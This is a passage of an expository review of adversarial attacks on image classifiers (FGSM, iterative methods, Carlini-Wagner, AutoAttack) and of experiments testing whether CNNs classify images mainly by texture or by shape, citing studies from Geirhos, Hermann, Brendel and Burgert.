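MNIST digits are the simplest check on the texture explanation because they are strokes of ink on a blank background. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked them using FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a linear softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper, non-convolutional network had an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues tested a CNN with two convolutional layers, which labelled 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly but only 6.4% after FGSM with a budget of 0.3.

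These budgets are about ten times the 8/255 typically used for photographs, and the changes are visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the choice by arguing that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the digit. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn the whole image grey. CNNs, like linear classifiers, can therefore be vulnerable without relying on texture.

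Carlini and Wagner also started from entirely black and entirely white images, which have no texture or shape to disturb. For each image, they found perturbations that made the network classify it as each of the ten digits. None of the perturbed images looked like the target digit.

Their main experiments allow a comparison between digits and photographs. They trained CNNs on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used Google's Inception v3, also a CNN, for ImageNet. The table gives results for L-infinity attacks with a randomly chosen target class. An attack counted as successful if it produced the target label, however much it changed the image.

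| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM: success rate | 42% | 51% | 2% |
| Iterated FGSM: success rate | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Carlini and Wagner: success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner: average largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| The same in brightness levels out of 255 | 41 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A single gradient step usually fails to make the network predict one particular class out of 1,000, but taking several steps almost removes this difficulty. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the largest change to any pixel value averaged only 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about one brightness level.

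The last two rows bear less obviously on the texture question. Digits needed a change twelve times larger than CIFAR-10 photographs did. Part of the difference comes from the number of pixels. If the required change shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis suggests, then the MNIST figure of 0.16 implies about 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.009 for ImageNet. The ImageNet result is close to its prediction, but the CIFAR-10 result is six times smaller than predicted. That gap could come from reliance on texture, from the CIFAR-10 network's heavy overfitting and clean accuracy of only 80%, or from the strong contrast of ink on a blank page. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether texture makes photographs easier to attack.

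Tests with fixed budgets on ImageNet give a less tidy picture. Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images, and it cut Inception v3's accuracy roughly in half with a budget of only 2 brightness levels. Larger budgets, up to 32, made little further difference. A second paper by the same three researchers, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), compares the two iterative methods on an Inception v3 with a clean accuracy of 78.3%:

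| Budget in brightness levels | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Accuracy under the iterative least-likely class method | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Testing only with the basic iterative method at a budget of 8 would have put the network's robust accuracy at 26%. An attack with the same budget, step size and number of steps, but a different objective, showed that it was at most 1.8%. Ortega Caro and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time, which showed that by 2020 there was little left to measure on undefended networks at this budget.

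### Why perturbations transfer, and why targets often do not

Szegedy and colleagues' first experiments on transfer between model designs used MNIST and no convolutional networks. Perturbations computed for a linear classifier with a heavy penalty on its weights raised the error rates of two deeper networks to 47% and 48%, whereas random noise twice as large gave error rates of 4% to 5%. Perturbations computed for one of the deeper networks did not transfer to the linear classifier, whose error rate stayed at 21%, its rate on unaltered digits. These perturbations were less than half as large as those computed for the linear classifier, so their size, rather than the difference in design, may explain why they failed to transfer.

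*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reports a test on ImageNet of whether adversarial examples made for one copy of Inception v3 also fool another. The two copies differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. At a budget of 16, the second copy misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples that had fooled the first, 46% of those from the basic iterative method and 13% of those from the iterative least-likely class method. This order is the reverse of the methods' success rates against the first copy. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit because each step exploits more details of one network's weights that another network does not share.

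Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer between five ImageNet CNNs of different designs, using 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted examples from an iterative attack on one network reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. The perturbations were larger than those Kurakin and colleagues used, which may explain why transfer seemed much better. The root-mean-square change was about 23 brightness levels per value, more than a budget of 16 allows. When Liu and colleagues kept this change below 2 levels, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly.

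A second network almost never gave a targeted example its target label. The main reason is probably that a targeted example has to land in the region of one particular class, which may lie in a different direction for each network, while an untargeted example can land in any of the 999 wrong classes. Liu and colleagues chose target labels far in meaning from the correct ones, which made accidental matches less likely.

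Liu and colleagues improved the results by attacking several networks at once. The competition report *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) explains that a perturbation that fools every network in a group is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. A large proportion of the targeted examples made this way kept their target labels on other networks. Some also worked on Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose design, training images and list of labels the researchers did not know. According to the competition report, the proportion of examples that transfer still ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the networks and the data.

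Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other. They concluded that Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of transfer, in which a perturbation lines up with the weights of every network, does not hold for ImageNet. They point instead to decision boundaries, which did line up well across networks. The near-right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 values per image typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.003. Gradients 87 degrees apart would have a cosine similarity of 0.05, about twenty times what chance gives, and that could be enough for a large perturbation to transfer.

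The transfer of attacks between networks is weak evidence about whether texture makes them vulnerable. CNNs trained on the same photographs might share weaknesses because they learned the same textures, but learning the same local shapes would have the same effect. Networks trained on digits also share weaknesses.

### AutoAttack

The gap between 26% and 1.8% for Inception v3 matters more in tests of a defence. Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks, step sizes and number of steps for testing it, and weak choices made the defence look better than it was. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2015, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it every time. The training had made the network's scores about a hundred times larger, so the softmax probabilities were almost exactly 0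 or 1 and many gradients rounded to zero, a case of gradient masking. Adversarial examples still existed, and the margin objective could find them because it bypasses softmax.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone could run without adjusting it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

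Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks when progress slows. Large fixed steps can explore the whole budget but cannot converge on a maximum of the loss, while small ones reach only the nearest maximum. Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε, the full width of the budget, and adds part of the previous step's movement to each new step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and at shorter intervals after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

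The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" are the scores before softmax:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The DLR loss divides a margin like Carlini and Wagner's by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. For a picture of a cat with scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the labels and the DLR stay the same, but the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss on nine wrong classes in turn.

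The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), steps to a linearised decision boundary as DeepFool does, but biases each step towards the original image. After crossing the boundary, it moves part of the way back towards the original image and tries again, so the perturbation shrinks. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within a perturbation budget, so they can fail on different images.

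Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients, so a defence that only spoils them gives no protection against it. In each of up to 5,000 attempts, it changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change only if it brings the network closer to a mistake.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six variants of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the cross-entropy loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the most consistently successful ordinary variant and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size. Thus, even if PGD finds nearly the highest cross-entropy loss that gradients can reach, as Mądry and colleagues conjectured, another gradient-based attack can still fool the network on images where PGD fails.

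The full AutoAttack was then run on more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10% for 13 models, and several defences were broken. AutoAttack+, which needs slightly more computation, gave a lower figure in all but one case. The attacks and their settings were the same for every model, so the differences could not come from tuning against each defence.

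A fixed test cannot exploit the peculiarities of a new defence. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum that every defence should pass, not as the strongest possible attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore lists both each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its accuracy under the best attack known. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

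## Experiments that set texture against shape

Researchers have studied which visual information CNNs rely on by testing them with textures, small patches and images with contradictory cues instead of adversarial perturbations. Success rates under attack do not show this, because they measure only how often a network fails. The results of these experiments are the main evidence for the first premise of the texture argument, that CNNs classify images mainly by texture.

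### Recognition from Gram matrices

In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) proposed describing texture with Gram matrices. Suppose one filter responds with 2, 0 and 1 at three positions, and another with 1, 0 and 3. Their entry in the matrix is 2 · 1 + 0 · 0 + 1 · 3 = 5. Shuffling the three positions leaves the entry at 5, because each pair of responses moves together. Rearranging only the second filter's responses to 3, 0 and 1 changes the entry to 7, because the two filters' strongest responses now fall at the same position.

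To generate a texture, Gatys and colleagues computed the Gram matrices of a source image in several layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained on object recognition. Starting from random noise, they then used the gradient to adjust the pixels, as an attacker does, but to reduce the squared difference between the two images' Gram matrices. Matching only the first layer gave little more than noise. Matching every layer up to the fourth pooling layer gave textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When the source was an ordinary photograph, the result kept small pieces of the scene intact but scattered them. The method reproduced very regular structures such as brick walls poorly, and *Texture Mixing by Interpolating Deep Statistics via Gaussian Models* (2018) also reports that plain Gram matrices miss patterns that extend over long distances.

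Gatys and colleagues then tested how well objects can be recognised from these statistics alone. They trained a linear classifier to name ImageNet objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring, was 87.7%. The full network scored 88.6%, so discarding the spatial layout lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

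This is weaker evidence for texture than it appears, because the features in that layer are large. By the receptive field formula, each unit has a field 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Even if the pixels near the centre have most of the influence, one response could reflect the shape of a whole head or wheel. The Gram matrix also has 131,328 distinct entries, computed from only 25,088 responses, so it can preserve a lot besides texture. The network evidently did not need the positions of its large features, but those features may have included shapes.

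### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets avoid this ambiguity by limiting the receptive field. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, that replaces most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which combine responses only at a single position. The receptive field is therefore only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. For each patch of that size, the network computes 2,048 feature values, and a linear classifier turns them into a score for each class, called the class evidence. The network averages the evidence over all patches before applying softmax.

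Because the average is unweighted, a patch contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6%. With 17-pixel patches it was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, and Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. Most of what a CNN achieves on ImageNet is therefore possible without any relationship between distant parts of the picture. (The limited patches later made BagNets useful in certified defences, since a local change can affect only a few of the scores.)

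A BagNet's accuracy does not show that ordinary CNNs work the same way, so Brendel and Bethge ran several tests comparing the two. In one, they covered image patches with their average colour, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effects of covering well-separated patches add up. In VGG-16, they nearly did so when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions between patches.

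In another test, they used a BagNet's class evidence to select the 100 most important 8 by 8 patches, about 13% of the image, and masked them in the input to other networks. Masking the patches selected with the 17-pixel BagNet reduced the average probability of the leading class to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. This lowered the probability more than masking patches selected by four standard methods that had access to the target network's own gradients or activations. The networks were evidently sensitive to many of the same small regions.

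VGG-16 also recognised photographs that the texture algorithm had scrambled, with 79.4% accuracy compared with 90.1% on the originals. People found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The test favours VGG-16, because the algorithm optimises the scrambled image to reproduce the statistics of a CNN's hidden layers. Brendel and Bethge note that the algorithm does not work for ResNets or DenseNets, another family of deep CNNs. Overall, their comparison supports a patch-based account of VGG-16 well, but only partly supports one of deeper networks. Many of the influential patches also contained eyes, legs or the edges of objects, which are local shapes.

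### The cat with elephant skin

A more direct test is to show a network one class's shape with another's texture. Researchers can make such pictures by style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). The algorithm changes the pixels of a noise image to minimise

α · L(content) + β · L(style)

The content loss compares the network's responses to the new image with its responses to a photograph, position by position, in one fairly deep layer. The style loss compares the new image's Gram matrices with those of a second image, such as a painting, in five layers. The weights α and β set the balance between the two losses. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style cannot be completely separated, and that usually no image perfectly matches the content of one image and the style of another.

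Geirhos and colleagues used a photograph of a tabby cat as the content and elephant skin as the style. The table gives the three most probable labels from a standard ResNet-50.

| Elephant skin alone | Original cat photograph | Cat with elephant skin |
|---|---|---|
| Indian elephant, 81.4% | Tabby cat, 71.1% | Indian elephant, 63.9% |
| Indri (a lemur), 10.3% | Grey fox, 17.3% | Indri, 26.4% |
| Black swan, 8.2% | Siamese cat, 3.3% | Black swan, 9.6% |

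The mixed picture still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier gave it the same three labels as the skin alone, in the same order. Those labels account for 99.9% of the probability, leaving at most 0.1% for all cat breeds combined.

To find out how general this was, the researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly, so that a network would not follow one cue merely because it could not recognise the other. They then used style transfer to make 1,280 images that combined the shape of an object with a texture, and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

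Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, then a burst of visual noise intended to limit further processing in the brain. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers asked participants which object they saw and did not mention shape or texture. They mapped the networks' 1,000 ImageNet labels to the same 16 categories.

The score, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

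shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If an image has the shape of a bottle and the texture of a clock, "bottle" counts as a shape answer and "clock" as a texture answer. Any other answer, such as "truck", is not counted.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

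Random guessing would give about 50%, so AlexNet had a mild texture bias, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 had strong ones. A different group of human participants still showed a substantial shape bias when the researchers told them to ignore the shapes and click on the textures.

The networks' preference depended more on how the researchers made the images. Geirhos and colleagues also cut textures to fit the silhouettes of objects, without style transfer, and found a weaker texture bias. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018), VGG-19 classified 40 silhouettes filled with the texture of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. The network gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for 23 images and a lower one for 17, a split that would often occur by chance.

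The average hid a large difference between man-made objects and animals. Shape ranked above texture for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only three of the 20 animals. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five of the 40 images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. A later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, states that the networks in this experiment classified by texture, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

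Style transfer gives a much clearer result, but it defines texture by a CNN's Gram matrices. Critics, including Kim and colleagues, doubt that it cleanly separates texture from shape, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) calls shape bias a useful but incomplete measure.

### Where the bias comes from

If convolution itself caused the texture bias, changing the training would make little difference. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the training images, the task and the network's design, and tested the resulting networks on Geirhos and colleagues' images. They also reported shape and texture answers separately. Their standard ResNet-50 gave the shape's category for 11.7% of images and the texture's for 48.4%. Its shape bias of 19.5%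 leaves out the roughly 40% of answers that matched neither.

The training images had the largest effect on shape bias. Programmers usually augment these images, altering them at random to add variety. One standard step crops a region covering 8% to 100% of the image and resizes it. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain only fur, but the network is still trained to classify it as a cat. When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in the three other CNNs they tested.

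They then added colour distortion, blur and noise, which make surface detail a less reliable clue. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| With colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
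| With crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| With more frequent augmentation and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the network got better at using shape rather than only getting worse at using texture. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that similar augmentation also increased the shape bias of a vision transformer.

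Changing the training task had smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues trained some networks to recognise whether a picture was upright or had been turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, then froze the convolutional layers and trained only the later layers to classify ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels throughout. But its answers matched the shape only slightly more often, 14.2% of the time compared with 13.5%, and matched the texture much less often, 29.8% compared with 48.2%. Almost all of the apparent gain in shape bias therefore came from poorer recognition of texture. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar internal responses to different alterations of the same picture, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. Ordinary training on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%, which suggests that the alterations mattered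 more than the task.

Changing the network's architecture did not remove the texture bias either. Hermann and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 that replaced convolution with local attention, an operation that weights nearby positions according to their content. Its shape bias was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a convolutional network trained in the same way. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases ranging from 14.9% to 36.7%. Among 16 high-performing ImageNet models, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias, but they still classified images by texture more often than by shape.

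These results suggest that the reliance on texture comes more from training on ImageNet with its usual augmentation than from convolution itself. Hermann and colleagues suggest that one reason is that ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, which a classifier may need to tell apart by their coats.

### Texture in unaltered photographs

Cue-conflict pictures are artificial, and texture covers much more of them than of most photographs. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, therefore looked for the influence of texture on how networks classify ordinary images. They first gave several ImageNet networks 362,880 synthetic pictures of textures in 56 categories and recorded which object labels each category received. Many of the associations made sense, such as waffled textures with waffle irons and grids with window screens. None of the pictures showed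 a whole object, but texture alone was enough to make ResNet-50 more than 96% confident in its label for over 25,000 of them.

To decide which texture each real photograph contained, Hoak and colleagues then compared the network's output probabilities for the photograph with the object labels associated with each of the 56 textures, and chose the closest match. They called the texture most often assigned to a class its dominant texture. On ImageNet's validation photographs, accuracy was much higher when an image had its class's dominant texture than when it had another, with gaps of up to 66% depending on the network.

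Hoak and colleagues repeated the analysis on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs chosen because ImageNet networks confidently mislabel them. Researchers call these unperturbed photographs "natural adversarial examples". More than 90% had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the dominant one for the class the network wrongly predicted. They concluded that texture bias explains these errors.

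That conclusion is too strong, because the method identifies a photograph's texture from the network's own output. If a network mislabels a snail as a honeycomb, its output probabilities will resemble those it gives for textures it associates with honeycombs, and the method will assign one of those textures whether or not it appears in the photograph. The method will therefore tend to assign the "wrong" texture to misclassified photographs, even if the network made the error for some other reason, such as a misleading shape or background.

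Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgement. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 photographs and chose among four textures, one of which was the method's choice. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed". The photographs came from the ordinary validation set, which ResNet-50 mostly labels correctly, so the check provides little evidence about ImageNet-A, where the circularity matters most. A system that identified textures independently of the classifier would give a fairer test. Hoak and colleagues left gradient-based perturbations to future work, so their study provides no direct evidence about attacks.

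### What CNNs can use besides texture

The BagNet results support the claim that local information is enough for much of ImageNet classification, and Hoak and colleagues' synthetic pictures show that texture alone can produce confident predictions. Several of the same studies also show that CNNs can use other information.

Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on images that could be labelled by either shape or texture. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, large letters made of small copies of another letter, because both tasks then involve the same 26 letters at different scales. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. CNNs therefore have no inherent difficulty learning the larger form.

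Geirhos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer replaced each picture's texture with that of a random painting. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of only 16.4% on the stylised pictures, which suggests that it depended heavily on the original textures. Training on the stylised pictures raised the accuracy to 79.0% and the network's shape bias from 22% to 81%, though the higher shape bias alone does not show that the network would resist attacks. BagNets trained on the stylised pictures reached 48.9% with 33-pixel patches and 10.0% with 9-pixel patches, so the ResNet-50 trained on them must have been combining information over longer distances.

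Networks that classify mainly by texture still retain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained linear classifiers on their internal responses to identify the shape or the texture of a cue-conflict picture. With responses from AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. With responses from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Accuracy for shape fell in later layers, so both networks appear to lose some of this information before the final output.

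Shape still had some influence on ResNet-50's answers. The network chose the shape's category 11.7% of the time. If it had ignored shape entirely, and the 51.6% of its answers that did not match the texture had been spread evenly over the other 15 categories, each would have received about 3.4%. Traces of the original texture that survived style transfer might account for part of the difference. Baker and colleagues concluded from other experiments that CNNs can use local shape but have no access to global shape, and local shape would be enough to produce this result.

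Reliance on texture also varies among more recent models, most of which are transformers. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that its model's balance between shape and texture was closer to that of people than any earlier model's. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined whether recent transformers separate objects from their backgrounds by shape. In several models, simple classifiers could read this separation from the internal responses no less accurately when the textures were randomised, although the study does not rule out that the models also use texture.

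*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image models on cue-conflict pictures based on a smaller version of ImageNet. Models trained in the usual way still classified the pictures mostly by texture, while those whose training also used language relied markedly more on shape.

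## Experiments that remove texture or shape

A network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may not need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph, where the two agree. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each class, and a normal picture of a cat gives "cat" 3 points for the fur and 2 for the ears, and gives every other class at most 1. "Cat" still wins by at least 2 to 1 if the fur is smoothed away, and by at least 3 to 1 if the ears are hidden. But if a picture combines a cat's ears with elephant skin worth 3 points, "elephant" wins by 3 to 2. This network has a texture bias, yet removing either cue alone from normal pictures does not reduce its accuracy.

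The premise that CNNs classify images mainly by texture is about ordinary photographs. Testing it requires measuring feature reliance, which is the accuracy a network loses when an experimenter removes one kind of visual information. In September 2025, Burgert and colleagues proposed such a measure and raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment.

### Objections to the cue-conflict pictures

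Their main objection is that the "texture" in these pictures includes more than surface pattern. Style transfer also copies the colours of the source, so a picture given the texture of elephant skin turns grey. It can copy local shapes too. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many bottles side by side as a texture, so a network that outputs "bottle" may have recognised the shapes of the small bottles.

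Style transfer also applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. If this strengthens the texture bias, the bias should be weaker when textures are cut to fit silhouettes, as Geirhos and colleagues found.

The remaining objection is that the human participants chose their answers from a screen of silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. This could have inflated the human shape bias of 95.9%, but it cannot explain the networks' answers.

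### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories, and altered them to remove shape, texture or colour.

The researchers removed shape with patch shuffling, which cuts a picture into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. A cat's face may fit inside one square, so this mainly destroys global shape. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts through faces and paws, so the researchers treat it as removing local shape too.

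To remove texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. For a grey image I, the new value at pixel p is

I′(p) = Σ w(p, q) · I(q) / Σ w(p, q)

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σₛ²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))² / 2σᵣ²)

where q runs over the pixels near p. The first factor reduces the weight of distant pixels, as in a Gaussian blur. The second reduces the weight of pixels that differ in brightness. If σᵣ is 30 brightness levels, a neighbour that differs by 10 levels keeps about 95% of its weight and one that differs by 100 keeps 0.4%. The filter therefore evens out the slight variations within grey fur but hardly mixes the fur with a white wall behind it. (Stalder and colleagues use bilateral filtering as part of a defence against attacks.)

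Converting the pictures to greyscale removed colour.

To check what each alteration did to the picture, the researchers measured texture by the local variance of brightness and the share of energy at high frequencies, and shape by how well the edges and brightness gradients matched those in the original. Of five smoothing methods, the bilateral filter gave the best compromise between reducing fine detail and preserving edges.

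Twenty people then classified the pictures. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participants chose one of 16 written labels or "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures. A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half the total probability, so an output with no category above half scored no better than a participant's "not clear".

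| Accuracy retained | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
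| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The rule for counting answers somewhat exaggerates the losses. When the researchers accepted whichever category had the highest probability, the ResNet-50 kept 84% of its accuracy without texture and 36% without local shape, so removing local shape still reduced accuracy more.

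Training the same network with the modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy it retained without local shape. The recipe makes 600 passes through the data, using pictures that have been blended, partly erased or pasted together. Newer designs did not always bring the same gain, as EfficientNet retained only 24% and MobileNetV3 22%. The ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that transformers are inherently better at using shape.

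The modern ResNet-50 also kept more accuracy without texture. It apparently has several cues that are each enough to classify many pictures, like the classifier that could recognise a cat by its fur or its ears. Low reliance on a feature in this sense means that the network can do without the feature, though it may still use it.

### Photographs, medical images and aerial views

A network's reliance on shape or texture also depends on what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on five collections of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of aerial or satellite images. Removing local shape did the most harm on photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in pictures of skin or stained tissue. Removing texture reduced the accuracy of the remote-sensing networks much more than that of the others. Fields and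 residential areas are largely defined by repeated patterns, so texture helps to identify them.

Part of this contrast comes from how the networks were trained. Most of the photograph networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while those for medical and remote-sensing images were trained from scratch. Photograph networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than the pretrained ones. Pretraining the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet reduced the performance they lost when texture or colour was removed, in some cases by 20%, but did not change the overall pattern.

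Reliance on texture and local shape also varies between classes. For the average ImageNet class, relative accuracy was 62% without texture and 24% without local shape, and 88% of the 1,000 classes depended more on local shape. Texture therefore matters more here than in the 16-category test, probably because that test does not require telling dog breeds apart. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have conspicuous repeated patterns.

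### Did the alterations do equal damage?

The researchers chose most of the 800 photographs according to how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them. The photographs therefore probably show especially clearly the features that network relies on, and the standard ResNet-50 did better on the unaltered pictures (95.4%) than ConvNeXtV2 (94.0%) or CLIP (93.6%), though both are stronger models. This selection makes comparisons between networks less fair, but it does not obviously favour local shape over texture, and the analysis of all 1,000 classes gave the same ranking.

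The false edges that patch shuffling creates are a more serious problem. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide boundaries from a shuffled picture onto the original, leaving everything else in place.

| Accuracy | Unaltered | 8 by 8 boundaries only | 8 by 8 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
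| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Thin lines across an otherwise intact picture caused almost half of the standard ResNet-50's total accuracy loss, though not all of that is an artefact, because the lines also interrupt some real edges. The lines barely affected ConvNeXtV2, but it still lost most of its accuracy when the squares were rearranged. Rearrangement therefore reduces accuracy by itself, but the 27.6% for the standard ResNet-50 overstates how much that model depends on local shape.

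Shuffling also disrupts small features, both texture and shape. A 33-pixel window, the size of the largest BagNet's patches, fits inside a 37-pixel square at only 25 of 1,369 possible positions, so about 98% of such windows contain a cut. Texture should suffer less than shape, because fur placed next to fur still looks like fur, but many of the cuts put fur next to grass. Part of the loss that Burgert and colleagues attribute to local shape could therefore come from disrupted texture.

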